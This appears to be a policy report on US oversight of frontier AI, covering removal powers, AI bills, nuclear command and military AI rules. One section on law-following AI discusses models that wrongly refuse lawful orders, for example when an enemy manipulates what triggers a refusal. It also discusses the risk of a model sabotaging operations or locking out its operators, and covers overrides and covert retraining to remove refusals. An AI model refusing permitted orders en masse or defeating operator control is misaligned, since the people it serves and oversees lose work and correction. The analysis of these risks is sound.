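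The Force coordinates policy and deals with companies, religious organisations and public interest groups. Trump's announcement gave it no enforcement powers and no stated role in policing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The Force has 120 days to recommend what the government should do about AI, according to a Reuters report cited in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), so its advice should arrive around early February. The Force could help agencies that have so far acted separately to coordinate. It cannot check the president, because he chose all its members and can replace them.

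Londono's remedy would depend on the FTC, which Congress designed to be independent of the president. But its chairman, Ferguson, now helps to lead the White House task force, and the president can dismiss him at will.

### Fixed terms and *Humphrey's Executor*

Congress created the first independent commission in 1887 to regulate the railways. It wanted experts to decide cases between powerful companies and the public without a president favouring his allies. It therefore gave many later commissions several members with staggered terms, whom the president could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The FTC, created in 1914, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Members of the Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, had the same protection from dismissal.

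The Constitution mentions no way to dismiss officials except impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. President Franklin Roosevelt later fired William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, over policy differences. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work mostly resembled that of a legislature or a court, so its members did not exercise the president's executive power. Dozens of agencies came to rely on that distinction. From the 1980s on, the Court increasingly doubted the distinction, because a body that writes rules and prosecutes companies looks very much like part of the executive.

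### The decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

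In the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them. He identified three of the FTC's powers as executive: making binding rules, enforcing them in its own proceedings and suing companies in federal court. An AI regulator would need at least one of these powers to stop a company from releasing a model.

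Roberts defended the result as more democratic because voters know whom to blame when one person is responsible. He also argued that agencies free of the president tend to fall under the influence of Congress. The history of the Atomic Energy Commission supports this, since its chairmen often had to satisfy the Joint Committee. His argument about voters works less well for secret uses of AI, because people cannot blame a president for something they never hear about. It also works less well in a president's second term, because voters can no longer vote that president out.

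In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of upsetting more than a century of practice and predicted "chaos" as courts worked out which other officials had lost their protection from removal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of commissions without cause.

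The decision also means that if Congress creates an independent AI commission with power to block models, it might end up giving that power to the president. When the Court has found a protection from dismissal unconstitutional, it has usually removed only that protection and left the agency's powers in place. Congress could add a clause cancelling the commission's powers if a court struck down its independence, but it would then risk having no regulator.

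### The kinds of independence that remain possible

The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and several exceptions may survive.

The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is the best-known independent agency. The Court has linked the Fed's special position to national banks of the early republic that presidents did not fully control. In a separate case that day, *Trump v. Cook*, it ruled in favour of a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case. On either reading, an AI regulator would have no comparable history to rely on.

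Bodies that only investigate and inform have a better chance of being independent of the president. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. An institute that tested models, inspected how agencies used them and reported to Congress might therefore keep fixed terms and protection from dismissal for its leaders, as long as it could not give companies orders.

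The pending lawsuit over the dismissals from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board may show whether this works, because the board's advisory role is much further from the kind of power that concerned the Court than the FTC's role is.

The Court also left open whether Congress can protect judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal. If it can, Congress might have a similar court hear appeals against an AI regulator's decisions. The Court also did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss junior officials whom a department head appoints. Protecting them from direct dismissal would be of limited use, because the president could replace the department head with someone willing to dismiss them. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not the passage reserving most of these questions, so only five justices supported that passage.

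### The bills before Congress

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which began as the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released that 269-page draft on 4 June 2026 and later divided it into separate bills. They and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

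Under that version, developers would publish information about their frontier models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The government could also suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

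Under the June draft, the president's influence could extend to the auditors of AI developers. The commerce secretary would appoint the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the centre would license the "independent verification organizations" that audit developers. Those auditors would be independent of the companies, but they would need a licence from a director who answered to the president through the commerce secretary.

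By early December Congress had three main AI proposals, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in October that competition and profit-seeking make self-policing inadequate, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

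All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. The president appoints the department's secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them. For the bills, the last two columns of this table give the minimum under general law, but a bill's final text could strengthen or weaken it.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the people in charge | Who may block a model | What Congress is told | Can courts review it? |
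|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | The president, with the Senate's consent, appoints the NSA's director | Nobody, under the order | Nothing, under the order | The order gives no right to sue |
| White House accord | Each company | Only the company | Nothing | No, because it has no legal force |
| FRONTIER Act | The president, through the commerce secretary | The regulator, by suspending it | What companies publish and committees can obtain | Yes, if a company challenges a suspension |
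| MONITOR Act | The president, through the commerce secretary | The regulator, by refusing approval | What committees can obtain | Yes, if a company challenges a refusal |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The president, through the commerce secretary | The regulator, which could also limit the growth of capabilities | What committees can obtain | Yes, if a company challenges an order |

Other members have introduced narrower bills. Senator Mark Warner's bill would create a framework for testing models before deployment, and one from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a way to shut down the most powerful systems.

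None of the three main proposals had become law by 4 December. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so supporters may need enough votes to override a veto. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, the party's new majorities would be about 31 votes short of an override in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

### A strong regulator or an independent one

Supporters of a strong regulator can point out that six of the largest technology firms have promised to audit themselves, but no official can make them do it. A body that could only publish reports could not stop a firm that decided a dangerous release was worth the criticism. Supporters can accept a regulator that answers to the president, as the Justice Department and most safety regulators already do.

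But a president could misuse the power to approve models. A regulator could delay a company that had criticised the government and quickly approve a friendlier competitor. It could also ask a developer to keep its best model for official use, and describe the public version as too dangerous. The export controls of June 2026 suggest how quickly the executive can act. Congress would give a lasting legal basis to a power that has so far depended on improvised measures.

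An understaffed regulator would present a different problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a rule requiring assessment before release restrains companies only as far as the agency can keep up with the models. It argues that because there are about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. Government assessors would be more independent of the developers, but not of the president.

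The administration has considered a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. A president cannot dismiss FINRA's staff, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the commission had reviewed the decision. If courts treated a private AI regulator the same way, officials whom the president could dismiss would have the final say over its most important decisions.

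Much of this conflict comes from asking one body to restrain both the companies and the government. Congress could separate the two jobs. A regulator under the president would license or suspend models, and an inspector outside the president's control would examine how the regulator used that power and how agencies used the models.

Congress already has an official with the necessary independence. The comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, serves a single 15-year term. The president nominates the comptroller general, usually from names that congressional leaders recommend, and the Senate must confirm the choice, but only Congress can remove the comptroller general. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that this removal power bars the comptroller general from exercising executive power. So an AI inspector on the same model could demand information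 and publish findings but could not block anything. The inspector would also need better access to intelligence agencies than the Government Accountability Office has.

### Substitutes for protection from dismissal

Congress can still make a regulator harder for a president to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority, before a commission can act. Suppose an AI commission had five seats, with no more than three for one party, and needed four votes to block a model. The president's party alone could not block a competitor's model. If the president dismissed both members from the other party, the remaining three could not act.

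The effect of such a deadlock would depend on what the law allowed companies to do in the meantime. Under the MONITOR Act, companies would need approval before releasing a model, so an empty commission would hold up every new model, and the industry would press the president to fill the seats. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies could release a model unless the commission suspended it, so a president could disable the law by dismissing members, as the 2025 dismissals disabled the privacy board.

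The Senate's power over appointments helps only before a nominee is confirmed. Senators can ask how the nominee would treat an AI model that the government wanted for itself, and reject the nominee if the answer is bad.

A duty to give reasons would last longer. Congress could require the regulator to explain each approval, refusal and exemption in writing, and to send any secret part of the explanation to the intelligence committees. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures of this kind. Written reasons would make favouritism easier to detect, because a committee could compare how the regulator treated similar models.

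They would also give judges something to review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or goes beyond the law. This protects companies better than it protects the public. A developer has a strong reason to sue if the regulator blocks its model. But when the regulator wrongly approves a model or ignores an agency's misuse of one, often nobody can show the specific injury that courts require, and judges rarely order an agency to take enforcement action. Courts can also be too slow to help. The June export controls ended within weeks, and most lawsuits take much longer.

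Expiry dates could restore some of the power Congress lost when the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto. If the law made every exemption or secret arrangement lapse after six months, the president would need majorities in both chambers to extend one.

Section 702, a surveillance law, expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress repeatedly failed to agree on renewing it. The agencies still expected to continue the surveillance until March 2027, because existing court approvals outlast the statute. This suggests that an expiry date on AI powers would need to end the activity itself as well as the authority to begin it.

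The president cannot dismiss state officials, which makes state laws a more dependable check on companies. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier safety laws. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop models, and the July FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that overriding state laws made it harmful overall. The sponsors included that provision to spare developers from differing state rules. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

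States may also have more reason to act after the November elections. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and five attorney general's offices. But state power does not extend to the federal government. California's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish its safety plan, but cannot make the NSA reveal how it used the same company's model.

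## Who may order the most dangerous uses, and who can refuse?

A regulator can decide whether a company may release a model, but it cannot control what a commander tells the model to do. The United States has the longest experience of controlling comparable orders, those to use nuclear weapons, and its elaborate safeguards bind everyone except the president.

### The president's sole authority to launch

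The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. This power comes from the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief and from procedures that presidents have set since Truman, not from a statute. The president may consult the defense secretary and the generals but does not need their agreement or that of Congress.

To order a nuclear strike, the president chooses from prepared options in a briefcase that a military aide carries. He then reads a code from a card to prove his identity to officers at the Pentagon. The officers send a short coded message to the crews, who check it against codes in a locked safe. Land-based missiles can leave their silos within minutes.

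Two safeguards prevent anyone else from using the weapons. Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle a weapon or its launch codes alone. In an underground missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and a crew in a second centre normally has to do the same. Coded locks, known as permissive action links, stop a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that its guards do not hold. President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, where a thief, an ally or a rogue officer might have seized one.

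Both safeguards test whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise or lawful. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Officers may refuse a clearly illegal order, as General Robert Kehler, a former commander of the nuclear forces, told senators in 2017. When a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, Kehler said he did not know.

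### Congress and first use

Since 2016 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would bar the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised a nuclear strike. Neither chamber has passed it.

The bill covers only first use and leaves a president free to answer a nuclear attack. The usual objection, that there would be no time to consult anyone, therefore concerns a case the bill leaves out. A Russian land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine much less. Once officers had detected and assessed the attack, the president might have under ten minutes to decide whether to fire American missiles before the incoming ones destroyed them, which is too little time for Congress to meet.

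Opponents' arguments are stronger in ambiguous cases. A president might learn that an enemy was about to launch, and a debate in Congress would warn that enemy. Some allies also rely on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first if a larger conventional army invades them, and that threat would deter less if it depended on a vote.

In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a faster check. Before any first use of nuclear weapons, the defense secretary would certify that the order was genuine, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. This would take minutes and let two more people refuse. However, the president can dismiss either official at will and turn to a deputy.

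Congress has shown little interest in the subject. In the essay *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (2026), Garamendi, a senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, argues that legislators defer too much to the military on nuclear strategy and concentrate on the details of weapons programmes. His main example is the Sentinel missile, for which only one company bid. The original estimate was $77.7 billion, and he now puts the lifetime cost at $264 billion. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the overrun was large enough that the law required the programme to be cancelled unless the Pentagon certified that it should continue. Congress held no hearings on the delays.

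Garamendi attributes this deference partly to the way Congress divides nuclear matters among committees, which he thinks amplifies hawkish voices. Congress can bind a president, but it has limited only the freedom to shrink the arsenal, not the freedom to use it. It has regularly required the country to keep at least 400 intercontinental missiles, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's version of the 2027 NDAA, contains another ban on reducing them.

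### Directive 3000.09

For AI, the main rule is an internal Defense Department policy. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, governs autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who explains that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy an autonomous weapon, which may then operate without a person approving each shot. The stricter control comes earlier, because three senior officials must normally approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these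 reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

Congress requires the department to report on its policy but has not set the policy itself. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and, until the end of 2029, report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the 2026 NDAA, it must also notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department still does not have to report again if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

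The executive can rewrite the directive at any time. In May 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told senators that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. He cited lessons from the war with Iran and said he expected the policy to change more often in future. On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". That would help against a rogue officer or a malfunctioning machine, but not against misuse by the president, who is at the top of the chain.

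Much of the military's current AI falls outside the directive because it advises people rather than firing weapons. In a sworn statement of June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven, the department's targeting software. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), that work helped to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war, or about one target every three minutes. Many people can review targets at once, so the pace alone does not prove that anyone approved them carelessly. But requiring a human decision does little good if the person has no time to disagree. The school strike that House Democrats later raised with the White House happened in this period. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error, and recent reporting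 indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

### The 2024 memorandum and the law on nuclear launch

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 covered a wider range of AI. The framework that came with it banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-risk uses, agencies had to assess the dangers, test the system and train its operators, though senior officials could waive some of these steps.

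No law requires a later president to keep such a framework. A new presidential memorandum overrides an old one wherever they conflict, so Biden's rules can bind agencies only where they are consistent with Trump's NSPM-11.

The 2025 NDAA, which Congress passed in December 2024, declares it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires deliberate human action. A president cannot repeal this alone, but it is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. It also protects the president's role, because keeping machines from deciding on a launch leaves the decision to a human, who under the present system is the president.

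| Rule | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Requires human judgment and senior approval for autonomous weapons | The defense secretary, whom the president can instruct |
| Framework of the 2024 memorandum | Bans some national security uses of AI and sets conditions for others | The president alone |
| 2025 NDAA, on nuclear weapons | Declares a policy of human action in carrying out a launch | Congress, by passing a new law |
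| NDAA reporting duties | Tell Congress about changes, approvals and waivers | Congress, by passing a new law |
| Senate committee's 2027 rules | Would turn much of the directive into law and ban AI launch decisions | Congress, if they become law |

### The Senate committee's rules of 2026

In May and June 2026 several senators introduced bills on military AI, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of their content into its draft of the 2027 NDAA. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

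The draft gives the vague phrase about human judgment some practical content. Each system would have to:

- let human operators supervise it and give them enough data to do so
- include a way to intervene or stop it, and fail-safes that allow manual control
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and the department's policies

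The department would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its independent testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but, unlike a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

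The draft would make the directive's review process law, but it does not mention the existing power to waive that process. This is its largest uncertainty, and Basumallik and colleagues think it unclear whether the waiver would survive. If it did, the deputy secretary could still exempt an urgent programme from the reviews, and Congress might not learn of the exemption for up to 30 days.

Other bills went further. Gillibrand's would ban most fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Senior officials would have to approve other high-consequence uses and notify Congress first, and the defense secretary would have to ask Congress before deploying a fully autonomous weapon, according to the University of Georgia's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*. The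 military therefore could not deploy such a weapon until Congress acted, whereas under a reporting duty Congress must pass a law to stop it.

The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that some military decisions, such as nuclear launch, are too consequential for machines however well they perform. For AI that uses force, Slotkin's bill includes a measurable standard, an error rate no higher than that of trained human operators. An early version of Maven would have failed this standard, because in tests it correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In snow, Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent.

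None of the Senate committee's rules had become law by the start of December, because the 2027 NDAA was still unfinished. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the committee's bill, even though members of their own party had largely written these rules. Schumer cited Trump's military actions against Iran and the bill's overall cost. The House passed its own NDAA on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

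The House version is less strict. It gives the department a year to update its policy and requires procedures to identify the commander responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that the House version does not strengthen human control. Both versions provide for tracking AI incidents, so some form of incident tracking is more likely to survive than the detailed Senate rules. A separate bipartisan House bill would write human oversight of AI weapons into law even if the NDAA did not, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

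Meanwhile, the department has begun to build the forces that the rules would govern. Its funding request for the group that develops autonomous weapons rose from $225 million in 2026 to about $55 billion in 2027. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, as The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports. The Senate committee's bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, but it had not passed when Hegseth made the announcement.

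### Approval by several people

Forethought suggests several ways to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opponents, including requiring more than one person to authorise their use and capping the autonomous force that any one person can command. Software could block a mission until it received digital signatures from, say, a commander, a military lawyer and a civilian official, so that nobody could get around a missing signature by pressuring a subordinate.

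Who signs matters more than how many sign. If all three signatories answer to the president, the arrangement, like the two-person rule for missiles, mainly stops subordinates from acting alone. The president could still replace anyone who refused, though this would take time and might alert others.

Requiring a signature from someone outside the executive branch would provide a stronger check, but it raises constitutional problems. A president would argue that nobody else may share command of the armed forces. Members of Congress probably could not be signatories, because the Supreme Court has barred Congress from controlling how officials carry out the law. Requiring a judge's signature would be easier to defend for operations inside the United States, where the surveillance court already approves wiretaps in advance.

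Some weapons may have to fire too quickly for officials to approve each shot. Michael told senators that a planned space-based interceptor might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. Officials could approve that defence in advance for a defined kind of target. But sending armed robots into an American city or a parliament building takes hours to prepare, so Congress could require several signatures for domestic deployments without slowing missile defence.

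### Limits on place and target

A geographic limit, or geofence, is software that stops a machine from operating outside a permitted area. It could keep an armed drone's weapons disabled everywhere in the United States except on a test range. Civilian drones have used a similar method to stay away from airports. The main weakness of geofences is that a software update can remove them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DJI used an update to replace most of its compulsory no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss.

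A military geofence would need protection against the same kind of change. The makers could store the map in hardware that accepts a new version only with several signatures. An enemy might still jam or falsify the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position, and the armed forces would want exceptions to defend their own bases. Geofences also do little to limit general AI models. An analyst can use a chatbot anywhere to draw up a list of protesters, and a hacking tool has no meaningful location.

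A ban on using AI against domestic opponents would directly restrict the purpose of its use. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already restricts the use of troops for ordinary law enforcement, but the Insurrection Act lets a president deploy them against a rebellion, with wide discretion to decide when one exists. A ban for AI would face the same difficulty, because few leaders admit to targeting opponents and instead call them terrorists, rioters or foreign agents. The word "solely" in Biden's framework left a similar loophole, since an official could usually cite a second reason for tracking a critic.

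Legislators could avoid some of this argument by banning actions rather than motives. A law could forbid using autonomous systems to block access to a legislature, court or polling station, regardless of who is inside. Such a rule would have helped South Korea's lawmakers more in December 2024 than a general ban on repression, because President Yoon claimed to be acting against "anti-state forces".

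### How law-following AI would work

The most ambitious proposal is law-following AI, meaning systems trained to obey the law even when the person instructing them orders otherwise. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues developed the idea in a 2025 article, where they warned of AI "henchmen" that would commit crimes on command. A law-following system would refuse a general's order to arrest the members of a court, as a conscientious officer should.

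Forethought supports the idea but lists basic open questions, including which laws a system should follow and how it should judge whether an action would probably break them. Military law offers a starting point. American service members may presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A model trained to that standard would refuse to fire on an unarmed crowd but would carry out an order whose legality lawyers seriously dispute.

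Even a narrow standard requires someone to decide what the law is. There are three main candidates.

**The government's own lawyers** know the operations and can answer quickly, but they work for the people giving the orders. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved waterboarding, so a model that followed their advice would have assisted the CIA's interrogators. In February 2025 Trump ordered every executive branch employee to follow his and the attorney general's opinions on legal questions, and a model bound by the same order could refuse him almost nothing.

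An AI developer could decide during training which orders its model should refuse. This would place that decision outside the executive branch, but it would give a private company influence over military decisions without voters' consent.

The courts have the best claim to settle what the law means, but they rarely rule on military operations in advance, so a model would usually have to predict their decision from earlier cases. Its predictions would be fairly reliable for an order to ignore a judgment already in force, but much less reliable for a new kind of cyberattack.

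Congress could reduce the disagreement by writing a short list of forbidden acts and having an outside body test models against it. Forethought similarly suggests a minimal set of constraints with broad public support, which researchers would first try out on many difficult cases. A shorter list would be easier to agree on and test, but it would leave out more abuses.

A model can also base a refusal only on the information it has. South Korean soldiers knew they were facing lawmakers, and some could see the building on television. A commander could tell a model that the same people were armed infiltrators, or divide an unlawful operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. One system could find an address, a second plan a route and a third unlock a door, and none would have grounds to refuse.

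### False refusals and lawful orders

Some lawmakers fear the opposite failure, a model that refuses a lawful order in battle. An officer who hesitates affects one unit, but copies of the same model might all wrongly refuse at once. An enemy that learned what triggers a refusal could cause one deliberately, for example by painting hospital symbols on missile launchers. Soldiers who had come to depend on the system might be unable to do its work themselves if it refused.

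The size of the problem depends on the error rate. If a model had to approve the 2,000 targets of those 96 hours in Iran and wrongly refused one in a hundred, it would delay 20 lawful strikes, about five a day. A legal team could review those. If the error rate were one in five, the team would have 400 to review, and commanders would soon demand a way to switch the safeguard off.

Most false refusals would do less harm if the model paused and referred the order to a human lawyer instead of rejecting it. Gillibrand's bill goes partway by requiring further human review when a system's output is uncertain or abnormal. A model that refuses should only decline to act, and never sabotage an operation or lock out its operators.

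If an AI system can refuse an order, someone must be able to override it, or the machine has a veto over the elected government. If the commander who gave the order can override the refusal, the safeguard becomes little more than a warning, although it leaves a record for investigators. A compromise would be to require a second official, from outside that commander's chain of command, to sign the override, and to notify the defence committees. The committees could be notified after the operation for strikes abroad, but the system could wait for a judge's approval before force is used at home.

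Politics makes even this compromise difficult. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, including Slotkin and Senator Mark Kelly, released a video reminding service members that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called it seditious. Both senators later introduced bills on military AI. Republicans who thought the video invited troops to disobey the president are unlikely to welcome software trained to disobey him.

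The Pentagon has already objected to limits set by a supplier. Michael told the Senate hearing that Anthropic's terms of service ruled out uses the department wanted, including battlefield management and directing missile interceptions, and that the company was not a reliable partner. Legislators who reject a company's restrictions might accept the same restrictions if Congress had written them, because voters can replace members of Congress.

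A statute would still have to address retraining. A department that holds a model's weights can train it not to refuse, often at modest cost, without changing how it otherwise behaves. To detect this, an inspector would need to test the deployed version with simulated unlawful orders, without warning and after every update. The 2026 NDAA's compulsory assessments would not guarantee such tests. They are not due until January 2028 and cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so a model reserved for a few senior commanders could fall outside them.

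## What changes when private companies own the capability?

The Defense Department can retrain a model to stop refusing orders only if it controls the model's weights, and frontier developers normally keep control of theirs. The government never had this problem with the atomic bomb, because it owned the weapons and the means of making them. To use a frontier model, the government must persuade a company to sell or find a legal way to force the company. Companies might therefore act as a check on the state, which nobody planned for in 1946. This idea was tested in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes.

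### The Manhattan Project and the AI industry

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's prices. In 2025 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI, and early in 2026 they planned to spend more than $600 billion that year. The gap is smaller than it looks, because some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and because the American economy has grown so much. The bomb cost a little under 1 per cent of one year's national output, and the four companies' investment in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.3 per cent.

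| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $2 billion by the end of 1945, all public | About $400 billion of investment by four companies in 2025, nearly all private |
| Workforce | About 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 | Thousands at each leading developer, and many more at chipmakers and data centres |
| Developers | One | About five |
| Owner of the product | The federal government | The developers and their shareholders |
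| Main customers | The armed forces | Businesses and the public |

Private companies did much of the work on the bomb too. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. But they owned neither the plants nor the product, and the government was the only customer. Anthropic's position is nearly the reverse. Government agencies provide less than 1 per cent of its revenue, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters story published by Mint. Anthropic could therefore lose the Pentagon as a direct customer with little direct effect on its revenue.

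Most people at Hanford and Oak Ridge did not know what they were making, whereas staff at a frontier developer generally do. They can also resign and say why, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. But they know much less about what a government customer does with the model.

### How nuclear power passed into private hands

Congress began to give up the government's nuclear monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Companies could build, own and run reactors with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. A licence lasted at most 40 years, and foreign companies could not hold one. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to the operators.

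Anyone whose interests a licence might affect could ask for a hearing, so outsiders could challenge decisions that officials had previously made among themselves. In 1971 a citizens' group in Maryland won a court ruling that forced the commission to take environmental damage seriously when it licensed plants.

The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964 let companies own the fuel as well. Congress phased out the leases, and from mid-1973 the operators of power reactors had to own their fuel. They bought natural uranium and paid the commission to enrich it, because only the government had enrichment plants. The government did not privatise its enrichment business until 1998.

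The state kept the weapons, the secrecy of Restricted Data and the power to inspect plants and revoke licences. It also kept an emergency power that a president can't use alone. If Congress declares a war or a national emergency, the regulator can suspend licences, take back fissile material and order a plant to operate, and the government must pay for any damage this causes.

The government attached these conditions when it handed over something it owned, and companies accepted them in order to enter the business. Frontier developers are already in business, and a licensing law would restrict what they can now do freely, so they have a reason to lobby against it and the money to challenge it in court. The nuclear regulator could also enforce its rules by withholding fuel. The nearest equivalent for AI is the supply of advanced chips, which other private companies design and make.

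### From contracts to seizure

The government can gain control over a frontier model in several ways, and the stronger ones generally need more people's consent.

| Option | What the government gains | Who must approve | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Use of a model on agreed conditions | The agency and the company | The company, by refusing, and rival bidders, by protesting |
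| Licensing | Power to hold back or suspend a model | Congress, by passing a law | A company that the regulator turns down, in court |
| Defense Production Act | First call on a company's products | The president or a department acting for him, while Congress keeps the power in force | The company, in court |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Ownership of the site and the work | Congress, by funding it, and the contractor | Losing bidders |
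| Part ownership | Shares, and sometimes a veto | The company, and Congress if the purchase needs new money | Mainly directors and shareholders |
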